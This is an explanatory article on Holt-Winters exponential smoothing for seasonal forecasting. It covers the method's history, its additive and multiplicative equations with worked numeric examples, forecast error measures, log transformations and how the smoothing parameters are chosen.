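# Holt-Winters exponential smoothing for seasonal forecasting: how it works and where it is used

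## Seasonal series, exponential smoothing and the origin of the method

Holt-Winters exponential smoothing is a statistical method for forecasting a series with a repeating seasonal pattern, such as the monthly sales of a product that sells best every December. It uses only past values of the series. After each new observation, it updates its estimates of the series' level, trend and seasonal pattern, and combines them to make a forecast. Charles Holt developed the method at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1957 with US Navy funding, and Peter Winters made it widely known in 1960. Goodwin (2010) reported in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing* that many companies still used it for short-term demand forecasts because it is simple, needs little stored data and is easy to automate.

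### The parts of a seasonal series

A time series is a record of the same quantity at regular intervals, such as a firm's monthly sales. Anyone who forecasts from the series alone assumes, as *Know Your Time Series* points out, that its past contains information about its future. Forecasters look for that information in a few components of the series.

The level is what would remain of the sales figures without trend, seasonal swings and noise. The trend is how much the level changes per month. A trend is useful for prediction only if it persists, and according to *Time series components*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, it is often hard to tell from an abrupt shift in the level. The seasonal pattern repeats every m periods, where the season length m is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and 7 for daily data with a weekly one. Booms and recessions are not seasonal, because nobody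 knows beforehand how long each will last. The remainder is random noise, which no method can predict.

In an example from Goodwin, a firm estimates in January that the current level of its sales is 500 units, that the level rises by 5 units a month, and that March has a seasonal index of 1.2, which means that March sales usually run 20% above the level. The forecast for March, two months ahead, is (500 + 2 × 5) × 1.2 = 612 units. The method is mainly a way to keep these three estimates up to date. In the simplest case, there is only a level to update.

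### Simple exponential smoothing

Suppose that a product has neither trend nor season, but that its average rate of sale may drift. An average of all past months would be too slow to follow the drift, while last month's figure alone would be mostly noise. Simple exponential smoothing takes a middle course:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the sales figure for month t, ℓₜ is the level updated with that figure, and α, the smoothing parameter, is a number between 0 and 1. The forecast for every later month is ℓₜ. If the old level was 500, the new sales figure is 540 and α is 0.3, the new level is 0.3 × 540 + 0.7 × 500 = 512.

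The same equation has a second form, which NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing* describes as the old forecast plus an adjustment for the last error:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

The one-step error eₜ is the observation minus the forecast made for it one period earlier. In the example it is 40, and 500 + 0.3 × 40 is again 512. So α is the share of each error that the method adds to the level, and it treats the rest as noise.

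The word "exponential" refers to the weights on past observations. The old level ℓₜ₋₁ is itself a weighted average of yₜ₋₁ and ℓₜ₋₂, and repeated substitution gives

ℓₜ = αyₜ + α(1 − α)yₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₜ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ᵗℓ₀

An observation j periods old therefore has the weight α(1 − α)ʲ. With α = 0.3, the newest month has a weight of 0.30, the month before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147, with each earlier month having 70% of the weight of the month after it. The latest twelve months together carry 98.6% of the total weight. The final term contains the starting value ℓ₀, whose influence shrinks at the same rate. Every past observation contributes to the forecast, but only the latest level has to be stored.

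### Holt's trend equation, and what it still misses

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts too low when a series grows steadily. If sales rise by 5 units every month, the level eventually rises by 5 units a month too. Because each month's rise in the level equals α times the forecast error, the error must be 5/α, or about 17 units when α is 0.3. The forecast stays too low by that amount for as long as the growth lasts.

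Holt's remedy was to estimate the growth too, by the same kind of weighted average:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

The trend bₜ is the current estimate of the change in the level per period, and the second smoothing parameter, β, is the weight on the newest change. The forecast h periods ahead is ℓₜ + hbₜ, so the forecasts lie on a straight line. With an old level of 500, an old trend of 5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the forecast for the coming month is 505. If actual sales that month are 525, the new level is 0.3 × 525 + 0.7 × 505 = 511, the new trend is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.6, and the new forecast two months ahead is 511 + 2 × 5.6 = 522.2.

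No choice of α and β lets the level and trend equations capture a seasonal pattern, because neither equation depends on the month of the year. For example, if a product sells 100 units in every month except December, when it sells 200, then by November the level is close to 100 and the trend is close to zero. The December forecast is therefore about 100, half of actual sales. With the same α and β, the December figure then raises the level to about 130 and the trend to about 3, so the January forecast is 133 when actual sales are back at 100. Raising α to 1 increases the January forecast to about 210. Lowering α reduces the January error but doesn't change the December error.

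Holt-Winters adds a seasonal index for each position in the cycle and uses a third smoothing parameter, γ, to update that index each time the position recurs. *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (Winters, 1960) also describes what happens when a method has multiplicative seasonal indices but no trend. If sales keep growing, the twelve monthly indices begin to add up to more than 12 because they include growth as well as seasonal variation.

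### From submarines to stockrooms

Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces exponential smoothing to Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst for the US Navy during the Second World War. In 1944 Brown was assigned to develop a model for tracking submarines. A mechanical computing device, the ball-disk integrator, used the tracking information to estimate the target's velocity and the lead angle at which a destroyer should fire its depth charges. Brown's model was essentially simple exponential smoothing of a continuous signal. In the early 1950s he adapted it to data in separate periods, developed methods for trends and seasons, and applied the technique to the demand for spare parts. Because it needed less data storage than moving averages, the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems during the 1950s.

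Holt worked independently of Brown, with support from the Office of Naval Research. Gardner writes that Holt's treatment of additive trends was similar to Brown's, but his treatment of seasonal data was entirely different. Holt described his method in a memorandum of April 1957. *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004) notes that authors cited the memorandum widely although the full version remained unpublished. A journal reprinted it 47 years later as Holt (2004). In the meantime, forecasters had learned the method from Winters, Holt's student, who tested it on three series of sales figures, which is why it carries both names.

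Winters wrote for firms that used rules to decide when to reorder an item and how much of it to order. These rules require a forecast of the item's sales every week or month, and a firm might apply them to tens or even hundreds of thousands of products. The forecasts had to be quick and cheap to make and easy to revise when new figures came in, and the method had to be explicit enough for a clerk or a computer to follow. Winters therefore left out prices, advertising, competing products and the state of the economy. He thought these were relevant to sales, but a model that included them would have to be built anew for each application. As a result, a price cut affects the forecast only after it has shown up in the sales.

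Storage was expensive too, and the method needed little of it. At the end of each month, the computer reads an item's new sales figure and replaces the old level, the old trend and the index for that month from a year earlier. It can then discard the sales figure. It keeps only one level, one trend and m seasonal indices for each item, which is m + 2 numbers, or 14 for monthly data. The three smoothing parameters need not be stored item by item, since many products can share them. The better of the two conventional methods in Winters's comparison multiplied the average of the last twelve months' sales by a seasonal factor, so it required 12 sales figures and 12 factors per item. For a firm with 50,000 products, Holt-Winters would store half a million fewer numbers.

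In 1964, the US Air Force was still using moving averages to predict demand for spare parts. *An Empirical Test of Exponential Smoothing* (Astrachan and Sherbrooke, 1964) compared moving averages with exponential smoothing on three sets of Air Force data.

### Two meanings of "triple"

Many textbooks and programs call Holt-Winters "triple exponential smoothing" because it smooths three quantities. The same name also refers to a different method, which smooths one quantity three times. Brown and Meyer (1961), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing*, smoothed a series, then smoothed the result, and so on, using the same α each time. They showed that if a series is a polynomial of degree N in time, plus noise, then combinations of the first N + 1 smoothed series yield least squares estimates of the polynomial's coefficients. Two rounds are enough for a straight line, and three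 for a quadratic curve, whose slope changes at a steady rate.

The SAS software manual *Forecasting Methods* uses "triple exponential smoothing" in Brown's sense and lists the Winters method separately. Brown's version has no seasonal index, so a user who picks it to forecast monthly sales will get a smooth curve that misses the December peak.

### Measuring the errors

The usual benchmark for a seasonal forecast is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same position in the last cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple forecasts, explains why two simpler benchmarks are unsuitable for seasonal data. A plain naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation, always lags behind the season, and the average of all past data is too low in the high season and too high in the low one. The seasonal naive forecast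 avoids both problems, but it ignores growth and carries last year's noise forward in full. The chapter also cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve even on the plain naive one.

Three measures of error recur in the literature on Holt-Winters. One is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. If sales in four months were 100, 120, 80 and 200, and the forecasts were 110, 115, 90 and 170, the errors are −10, 5, −10 and 30. The mean squared error is then 281, and the last month accounts for 80% of it. This measure suits a forecaster for whom one large miss is worse than several small ones. Because it is in squared units, authors often report its square root. It also cannot be compared between a product that sells in hundreds and one that sells in millions.

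The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, removes the units by dividing the size of each error by the actual value. In the example the four percentages are 10, 4.2, 12.5 and 15, and the MAPE is 10.4%. The MAPE is easy to explain, which probably accounts for its popularity, but it is unreliable when the actual values are small. A forecast of 4 units when 2 are sold is an error of 100%, and when nothing is sold the percentage is infinite or undefined. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed this with ordinary data, including monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which were zero in some months.

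Their own proposal was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the average absolute error of the forecasts by the average absolute error that a one-step naive forecast would have made on the past data:

MASE = average |eₜ| over the forecast period ÷ average |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the past data

If past sales rose or fell by an average of 25 units from one month to the next, the four forecasts above have a MASE of 13.75/25 = 0.55. For seasonal series, many authors base the denominator on the seasonal naive forecast, with yₜ₋ₘ in place of yₜ₋₁, so readers have to check which version a study reports. When forecasts reach many months ahead, a MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean that the method did worse than the naive method would have at that horizon, because the denominator comes from forecasts only one step ahead.

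These figures all depend on the data used to calculate them. A program that fits Holt-Winters to monthly data may adjust three smoothing parameters and 14 starting values to make the one-step errors on those data as small as possible. With three years of history, that is 17 adjustable numbers for 36 observations, so small errors are easy to get. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* recommends estimating the parameters on the earlier part of the data and judging the forecasts on the later part, called the test data. Winters already held back the later years of each of his series in 1960, but he also searched for the smoothing parameters that did best on those years, so his lowest errors are probably somewhat lower than a firm would have seen in practice.

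## The additive and multiplicative forms

In the additive form of Holt-Winters, the seasonal index is an amount. For example, a shop might sell 20 units fewer than usual in every first quarter. In the multiplicative form, the index is a factor, so the shop might instead sell 20% less than usual. The two forms give similar forecasts while the level of the series stays about the same, but can differ widely once the level changes.

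### The additive form

When a new observation yₜ arrives, the additive form updates the level, the trend and one seasonal index:

ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ

The forecast for h periods ahead, up to one full cycle, is then

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + hbₜ + sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

The level equation subtracts the seasonal index for that position in the cycle from the new observation, then averages the result with the expected level, which is the old level plus one period of trend. The trend equation is the same as Holt's. The seasonal equation subtracts the new level from the observation and averages the difference with the old index. The forecast for h periods ahead is the current level plus h periods of trend, plus the seasonal index for the period being forecast.

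All three updates are weighted averages of new evidence and an old estimate. The seasonal update uses the estimate from one full cycle earlier because the more recent indices belong to other positions in the cycle. In monthly data, for example, the update for March uses the index from the previous March, not the one from February. *Holt-Winters Method (Additive Models)*, a lesson from a statistics course, asks students to explain this choice.

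The level has to come first, because the other two equations contain ℓₜ. Winters updated the season next and then the trend, but the order of these two does not matter, since neither uses the other's result. A program also has to keep the old values until it has finished using them. If it overwrites the old level before it reaches the trend equation, the calculated change in the level is always zero, and the trend shrinks toward zero.

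The same updates have a shorter form, with the one-step error eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ):

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γ(1 − α)eₜ

*Distributional Holt-Winters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the corrections to level and trend in two steps. The observation without its season, yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ, equals the expected level plus the error eₜ. The level equation gives this value the weight α, so the new level is the expected level plus αeₜ. The level therefore changes by bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ. The trend equation gives this change the weight β, which adds αβeₜ to the old trend.

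The seasonal correction follows in the same way. After the level is corrected by αeₜ, the observation still differs from the new level plus the old seasonal index by (1 − α)eₜ. The index changes by γ times that difference, or γ(1 − α)eₜ. Jiang and colleagues calculate the seasonal index using the expected level, ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁, instead of the new level, so their correction has a single coefficient in place of γ(1 − α).

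### The multiplicative form

The equations that Winters published in 1960 are those of the multiplicative form:

ℓₜ = α(yₜ / sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

sₜ = γ(yₜ / ℓₜ) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ

ŷₜ₊ₕ = (ℓₜ + hbₜ)sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

The multiplicative form keeps the additive form's order of calculation but divides instead of subtracting. The level equation divides the observation by its seasonal factor, so sales of 90 in a quarter with a factor of 0.8 count as 112.5 units of ordinary sales. The seasonal equation divides the observation by the new level to get the newest estimate of the factor. The forecast extends the level by the trend and multiplies the result by the seasonal factor.

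In the multiplicative form, only the seasonal component is multiplicative. The trend is still added as a number of units per period, so without the seasonal factors the forecasts would lie on a straight line.

Gardner also lists the error corrections for this form. The level changes by αeₜ/sₜ₋ₘ beyond the expected rise, the trend by αβeₜ/sₜ₋ₘ, and the seasonal index by γ(1 − α)eₜ/ℓₜ. Because the level correction divides the error by the seasonal index, an error of 8 units moves the level more in a slack quarter than in a busy one. If sales in a quarter normally run at 80% of the level, 8 extra units there correspond to 10 extra units in an average quarter.

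Symbols for the smoothing parameters vary between publications, so it is worth checking them before copying values. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, uses β for the season and γ for the trend, the reverse of the equations above. Winters used A, B and C for level, season and trend. Chatfield also mentions an author whose parameters equal one minus Chatfield's, so a value of 0.9 in that author's notation is 0.1 in Chatfield's.

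### One quarter worked in both forms

Suppose a quarterly series has a level of 100 and a trend of 2 at the end of a year, and that α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.4. The additive indices for the four quarters are −20, 0, 30 and −10, and the equivalent multiplicative indices at a level of 100 are 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9. The new first-quarter value is 90.

The additive forecast for the quarter was 100 + 2 − 20 = 82, so the error is 8. The updates are:

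ℓ = 0.5 × (90 + 20) + 0.5 × 102 = 106

b = 0.2 × (106 − 100) + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

s = 0.4 × (90 − 106) + 0.6 × (−20) = −18.4

The corrections give the same numbers: 102 + 0.5 × 8 = 106 for the level, 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 for the trend and −20 + 0.2 × 8 = −18.4 for the index.

The multiplicative forecast was 102 × 0.8 = 81.6, with an error of 8.4. The updates are:

ℓ = 0.5 × 90/0.8 + 0.5 × 102 = 107.25

b = 0.2 × (107.25 − 100) + 0.8 × 2 = 3.05

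s = 0.4 × 90/107.25 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.8157

| | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the first quarter | 82 | 81.6 |
| New level | 106 | 107.25 |
| New trend | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| New first-quarter index | −18.4 | 0.8157 |
| Forecast, second quarter | 108.8 | 110.3 |
| Forecast, third quarter | 141.6 | 147.4 |
| Forecast, fourth quarter | 104.4 | 104.8 |
| Forecast, next first quarter | 98.8 | 97.4 |

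The other three indices don't change until their own quarters arrive. The forecasts differ most in the third quarter, where the multiplicative form raises the peak along with the level. In the next first quarter, the multiplicative forecast is lower than the additive one because the seasonal dip has grown too.

A single forecast error can change a distant forecast by more than the error itself. Before the new value arrived, the additive forecast for the first quarter of the following year was 100 + 5 × 2 − 20 = 90. It is now 98.8, an increase of 8.8 after an error of 8. Of that increase, 4 comes from the level, 1.6 from the seasonal index, and 3.2 from the trend, which rose by 0.8 per quarter and is projected four quarters ahead.

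### Forecasts more than one cycle ahead

The forecast equations above hold only up to m periods ahead, as Gardner notes. Five quarters ahead, sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ would be an index from a quarter that has not happened yet. Winters's solution was to reuse the latest m indices for as many cycles as needed. *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* (2025), a study of influenza forecasting, puts this into a formula. The index to use is

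sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ₍ₖ₊₁₎, where k is the integer part of (h − 1)/m

Here k is the number of complete cycles the forecaster steps back beyond the usual one. With quarterly data, k is 0 for the first four quarters ahead and 1 for the next four. In the example, five quarters ahead is a second quarter, so the additive forecast is 106 + 5 × 2.8 + 0 = 120 and the multiplicative forecast is (107.25 + 5 × 3.05) × 1.0 = 122.5. Eight quarters ahead, the forecasts use the seasonal index just updated and are 110.0 for the additive form and 107.4 for the multiplicative form.

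*Holt-Winters’ seasonal method*, a section of a forecasting textbook, prints this rule with an error. Taken literally, the printed rule gives the same index for all four quarters of the coming year. The section's forecasts use the correct indices.

A long forecast repeats the latest estimate of the seasonal pattern unchanged. In the additive form, the seasonal swings have a fixed size in units, while in the multiplicative form they widen as long as the trend is upward.

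### Constant or proportional swings

Winters recommended the additive form when the size of the seasonal swings does not depend on the level of sales, and the multiplicative form when it is proportional to the level. A doubling of the level shows how far the two can diverge. With the indices of the example and no trend, they predict the following:

| Quarter | Both forms at level 100 | Additive at level 200 | Multiplicative at level 200 |
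|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 180 | 160 |
| Second | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Third | 130 | 230 | 260 |
| Fourth | 90 | 190 | 180 |

The gap between the best and worst quarters stays at 50 units in the additive form and grows to 100 in the multiplicative form.

Whether the additive or multiplicative form is more plausible depends on why the level rose. If a retailer doubles its number of shops and each has the same summer peak, the total peak doubles. If a water company gains factories that use the same amount all year, while households water their gardens as before, the summer rise stays the same size. Winters thought proportional swings were more common in sales. R-bloggers' *"smooth" package for R. es() function. Part III. Multiplicative models* makes the same observation about forecasting practice in general.

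The choice of form matters even though the method keeps correcting its indices, because the corrections arrive late. Suppose a series follows the multiplicative pattern exactly and its level grows by 2 units a quarter, or 8 a year. Its third-quarter peak is 30% above the level, so the distance between the two grows by 2.4 units a year. In the additive form, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, each update adds γ(1 − α) = 0.2 times the forecast error to the index, so the index can rise by 2.4 units a year only if the error is 12 units. Once the updates have settled down, the third-quarter forecast is therefore 12 units too low every year, and by the same reasoning the first-quarter forecast is 8 units too high.

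The opposite mistake, using the multiplicative form when the swings are constant, has a less lasting effect in a growing series. The seasonal factors have to move towards 1 as the level rises, and again they lag. The third-quarter forecast is roughly 12 units too high when the level is near 100, but only about 6 units too high when it is near 200, because a fixed swing is a smaller share of a higher level.

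*Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* applies both forms to the number of nights international tourists spent in Australia each quarter from 2005 to 2015, a series whose level almost doubled. The multiplicative indices hardly changed over those eleven years, staying at 1.24 for the first quarter, the Australian summer peak, and 0.77 for the second. The additive indices had to grow in size as the level rose, from 9.5 to 12.2 million nights for the first quarter and from −9.1 to −13.0 million for the second.

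The multiplicative form also fitted the data better. Its one-step forecasts over the eleven years have a root mean squared error of about 1.58 million nights, against 1.76 million for the additive form. The two forms have the same number of parameters, so the better fit does not come from extra flexibility. However, these errors were measured on the data used for fitting, not on later quarters. The forecasts differ mainly at the peak. For the first quarter of 2017, the multiplicative form gives 83.8 million nights and the additive form 78.9 million, a difference of 6%. For the fourth quarter of that year, they agree to within 0.1 million nights.

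Even this series fits neither form exactly. From 2005 to 2015, the quarterly average rose 81%, from 34.2 million to 62.0 million nights, while the gap between the best and worst quarters rose only 46%, from 17.6 million to 25.6 million. Comparing only two years can mislead, but it is not unusual for seasonal swings to grow more slowly than the level. Chatfield notes that the seasonal effect may lie between additive and multiplicative, while Holt-Winters requires choosing one or the other.

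### How forecasters choose

Forecasters usually choose between the additive and multiplicative forms by inspecting a plot of the series. Chatfield describes this as a subjective judgement that is difficult to automate. Firms with many products usually avoid this judgement by applying the multiplicative form to every series.

He describes a commercial organisation that asked him why its Holt-Winters forecasts were "blowing up". The program used the multiplicative form, but the data were clearly additive, and nobody had plotted them. The program also failed to rescale the seasonal factors to an average of 1 after each year. A plot would have shown at once that the form was wrong, but it would not have revealed the fault in the program.

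One can check the plot numerically by dividing, for each year, the gap between the highest and lowest seasons by the year's average. If the average changes, the swings are proportional when this ratio stays about the same and constant when the gap itself does. If the level has barely moved over the whole history, neither the plot nor this calculation can show which form fits, because the data contain almost no information about how the seasonal swings would change at a different level. The choice then makes little difference to the next few forecasts, but it could matter a great deal if the firm expects its sales to double.

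A forecaster with enough data can also compare the two forms' errors on test data. These errors depend partly on how well each form projects the seasonal pattern when the level of the series changes.

### Series that cause trouble

Seasonal swings can shrink as the level rises, as they did in hourly earnings in Canadian manufacturing, one of the series that Chatfield re-analysed. Neither form describes this pattern, but the additive form comes closer. Suppose the level in the example doubles to 200 while the swings halve, putting the first quarter at 190 and the third at 215. With unchanged indices, the additive forecasts are 180 and 230, with errors of 10 and 15 units. The multiplicative forecasts are 160 and 260, with errors of 30 and 45.

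For the Canadian earnings, switching to the additive form made virtually no difference, presumably because the seasonal swings were so small compared with the trend. The choice between the two forms therefore matters more when the swings are larger, so a forecaster can focus on getting it right for series with large swings.

**Values at or near zero.** The multiplicative form divides by the seasonal index, so it fails when the index is zero, as it would be for a ski lift that normally has no sales in summer. An index slightly above zero makes the level very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the level is 100, there is no trend, and the off-season index is 0.02, so the forecast is 2 units. If 6 units are sold, the level equation converts them to 6/0.02 = 300 units of seasonally adjusted sales. With α = 0.5, the new level is 200, so four extra sales in the quietest season double the forecasts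 for the rest of the year. In the additive form, the index is −98, and the same 4-unit error raises the level only to 102.

Repeated updates can move an index into this region. If a shop has a first-quarter index of 0.8 and then sells nothing in that quarter for five years, updates with γ = 0.4 reduce the index to 0.8 × 0.6⁵ = 0.062. If the shop then sells 10 units in the first quarter of the sixth year, dividing by the index turns them into about 161.

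SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* therefore requires the series and all predictions to be strictly positive for the multiplicative form. Positive data do not guarantee positive predictions. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, note that even the point forecasts can become negative at long horizons. This happens because the trend is a straight line. Suppose the level has fallen to 40 after a first quarter, the trend is −3 a quarter, and the seasonal indices are those from the example before the update. The additive forecast becomes negative eight quarters ahead, when the projected level is 16 and the first-quarter index subtracts 20. The multiplicative forecasts stay positive longer, but they become negative from the fourteenth quarter ahead, when the projected level falls below zero. The busiest season then has the most negative forecast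 because its factor is the largest.

Temperatures, profits and net migration can all fall below zero. The additive form handles negative values without change, but the multiplicative form gives absurd results. For example, if a place has an average temperature of 5 °C, with −10 °C in January and 20 °C in July, its seasonal factors are −2 for January and 4 for July. If the whole climate then warms by one degree, the level rises to 6 °C and the January forecast falls to −12 °C.

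The same forecast would be different in Fahrenheit. The average is 41 °F and January is 14 °F, so the January factor is 0.34. After the same warming, the forecast for January is 14.6 °F, or −9.7 °C. The multiplicative form therefore predicts a colder January in Celsius but a warmer one in Fahrenheit, which makes it unsuitable for temperatures. The additive form predicts −9 °C with either scale, because it depends only on differences. Proportional swings make sense only for quantities with a natural zero, such as sales, passengers or kilowatt-hours.

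Adding a constant to all the data makes them positive, but it also changes how the multiplicative form behaves. In the worked example, the factors run from 0.8 to 1.3. If 100 is added to every value, the same swings give factors from 0.9 to 1.15, and doubling the original level no longer doubles the swings. The larger the constant, the more the multiplicative form behaves like the additive one, so it is simpler to use the additive form from the start.

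A seasonal method with γ = 0 differs from a non-seasonal one because the starting indices remain in the forecasts. Chatfield reports that many statisticians thought the two were the same. If a series consists of a fixed level and noise, and the forecaster estimates the indices from one year of data, each index is mostly that year's noise. With γ = 0, the index is never updated. Each forecast error then contains noise from both the new observation and the index, so the mean squared error is about twice as large as it would be without the indices.

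A positive γ gradually removes the old noise but adds new noise. When the level is known, the increase in the mean squared error settles at γ/(2 − γ), which is 25% for γ = 0.4. The increase can be larger in real data. Chatfield found that, even with the best γ, the seasonal form more than doubled the mean squared error for the yield on short-term government securities, which has no seasonal pattern.

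Setting the additive indices to 0, or the multiplicative ones to 1, and fixing γ at 0 removes the seasonal component and leaves Holt's method. When the seasonal pattern is weak and the data are noisy, Chatfield's result for the Canadian earnings suggests starting the multiplicative indices at 1 and keeping γ positive, so that a seasonal pattern appears only if the data keep supporting it. In his test, this gave a slightly smaller error than taking the starting values from the data.

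### The additive form on logarithms

The multiplicative form differs from the additive form applied to log yₜ, although the two are closely related. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so both methods make the seasonal effect proportional to the level of the series, and their forecasts are often close over a few periods.

The main difference is in the trend. In the additive form on logarithms, the forecast of log y is L + hB + S, where L, B and S are the level, trend and seasonal index on the log scale. To return to the original units, one takes the exponential:

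ŷₜ₊ₕ = exp(L) × exp(B)ʰ × exp(S)

Chatfield warns that taking logarithms to handle the season also makes the trend multiplicative, turning it into a growth factor, exp(B), that applies in every period. In the multiplicative form of Holt-Winters, by contrast, the level grows by the same number of units each period. Taking logarithms cannot make this form additive, because log[(ℓ + b)s] = log(ℓ + b) + log s, and log(ℓ + b) does not separate into a level part and a trend part. Akram and colleagues therefore consider a log transformation reasonable for purely multiplicative models but unavailable for those with some additive components.

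In the worked example, the starting level on the log scale is log 100, the trend is log 1.02 and the indices are the logarithms of 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9. The forecast for the first quarter is again 81.6. The difference appears after the value of 90, when the updates give a level of 107.12, a growth of 3.0% a quarter and a first-quarter index of 0.8158.

| Forecast | Multiplicative Holt-Winters | Additive form on logarithms |
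|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 110.3 | 110.3 |
| Third quarter | 147.4 | 147.8 |
| Fourth quarter | 104.8 | 105.4 |
| Next first quarter | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| First quarter five years ahead | 137.2 | 158.0 |

The two forecasts differ by 1% one year ahead and by 15% five years ahead, with compound growth causing nearly all of the larger gap. Modeling the logarithms suits a series expected to grow by a steady percentage, while multiplicative Holt-Winters suits one expected to grow by a steady number of units. The compound version is riskier over long horizons because the effect of overestimating growth compounds every period.

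The averages also differ. The multiplicative level, 107.25, is the ordinary average of the seasonally adjusted new value, 112.5, and the expected level, 102. Averaging their logarithms instead gives the geometric mean, √(112.5 × 102) = 107.12. The geometric mean is always lower, and the gap widens as the observation gets further from the forecast. On the log scale, a single very high value therefore raises the level less, and a very low value lowers it more.

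Taking logarithms also changes how errors are weighted. If a program chooses the smoothing parameters by minimising squared errors on the log scale, a forecast of 10 for an actual 11 counts as much as a forecast of 1,000 for an actual 1,100. In the original units, the second miss would count 10,000 times as much. According to Akram and colleagues, the log transformation implies proportional errors as well as a proportional season. This helps if the noise grows with the level, as it often does in sales. Chatfield recommends logarithms where both the season and the errors seem multiplicative. If the noise is constant in size, the log scale gives too much weight to periods with low values.

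Converting a forecast back from the log scale also usually gives the median, not the mean. Hyndsight's *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) explains that this holds when the forecast distribution is symmetric on the transformed scale. On the original scale, outcomes above the median then lie further from it than those below, so the mean is higher. If the log errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, which makes it 0.5% higher for σ = 0.1 and 4.6% higher for σ = 0.3. In the latter case, a firm that adds up median forecasts of 100 units for each of 1,000 products would plan for 100,000 units when it should expect 104,600. The median is a sensible forecast for a single product, but the firm needs the mean to forecast totals.

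Logarithms cannot handle zeros or negative values. *Transformations and adjustments*, another part of the textbook that covers the Australian tourists, states that no power transformation can, unless one adds a constant to all observations. The logarithm is one of the Box-Cox transformations, in which a parameter λ sets the strength. Setting λ = 1 leaves the shape of the data unchanged, λ = 0 gives the logarithm, and λ = 0.5 amounts to a square root. A value between 0 and 1, followed by the additive form, suits swings that grow more slowly than the level, like those of the Australian tourist nights. Swings that shrink as the level rises need a λ above 1, because logarithms would compress the high values and make the later swings even smaller relative to the earlier ones. In the earlier example of shrinking swings, the peak is 30 units above a level of 100 and later 15 units above a level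 of 200. After squaring, the two distances are 6,900 and 6,225, which is close to constant.

The benefit of transforming the data varies. *Transformations and adjustments* advises that often no transformation is needed, and that the forecasts are not very sensitive to the exact λ. Beaumont (2014), in *Data transforms with exponential smoothing methods of forecasting*, tested several transformations on many series from the M3 competition, a contest between forecasting methods. On the monthly data, exponential smoothing did significantly worse without a transformation than with some of the transformations tested. This is a reason to compare a transformed version with the two standard forms on later data when a monthly series has large swings and only positive values.

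## What the smoothing parameters do and how they are chosen

A one-step forecast error may be noise or evidence that the series has changed. The smoothing parameters determine how much each component is corrected in response. In the additive form, the level is corrected by α times the error, the trend by αβ times the error, and the seasonal index by γ(1 − α) times the error. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, an error of 100 units corrects the level by 30, the trend by 3 and the seasonal index by 21.

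### The level: quick response or little noise

A large α lets the level follow real changes quickly, but it also lets in more noise. The costs on both sides are easy to calculate for simple exponential smoothing. After a lasting jump in sales, the level has absorbed a share 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of the jump after n updates. If nothing has changed, the level still moves about, because it is a weighted average of noisy observations. Its variance, as a multiple of the variance of the noise in one observation, is

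α² + α²(1 − α)² + α²(1 − α)⁴ + … = α/(2 − α)

and the mean squared error of the forecasts increases by the same proportion.

| α | Updates until a weight halves | Share of a jump absorbed after three updates | Increase in mean squared error when the level is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 27% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 66% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 88% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 99% | 67% |

The best compromise depends on how much the level really moves. Gardner cites several proofs that, if the level takes a random step each period, the best α depends only on q, the ratio of the variance of the steps to the variance of the noise. It satisfies α²/(1 − α) = q, which gives an α of about 0.1 when q is 0.01, 0.27 when q is 0.1, and 0.62 when q is 1.

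### The trend: small errors, distant forecasts

Updating the trend requires more caution than updating the level, because a forecast h periods ahead multiplies the trend by h. Suppose α is 0.3 and sales exceed the forecast by 20 units, ignoring the seasonal index. With β = 0.1, the level rises by 6 and the trend by 0.6, so the forecast twelve months ahead rises by 6 + 12 × 0.6 = 13.2 units. With β = 0.5, the trend rises by 3 and the same forecast rises by 42 units, more than twice the original error.

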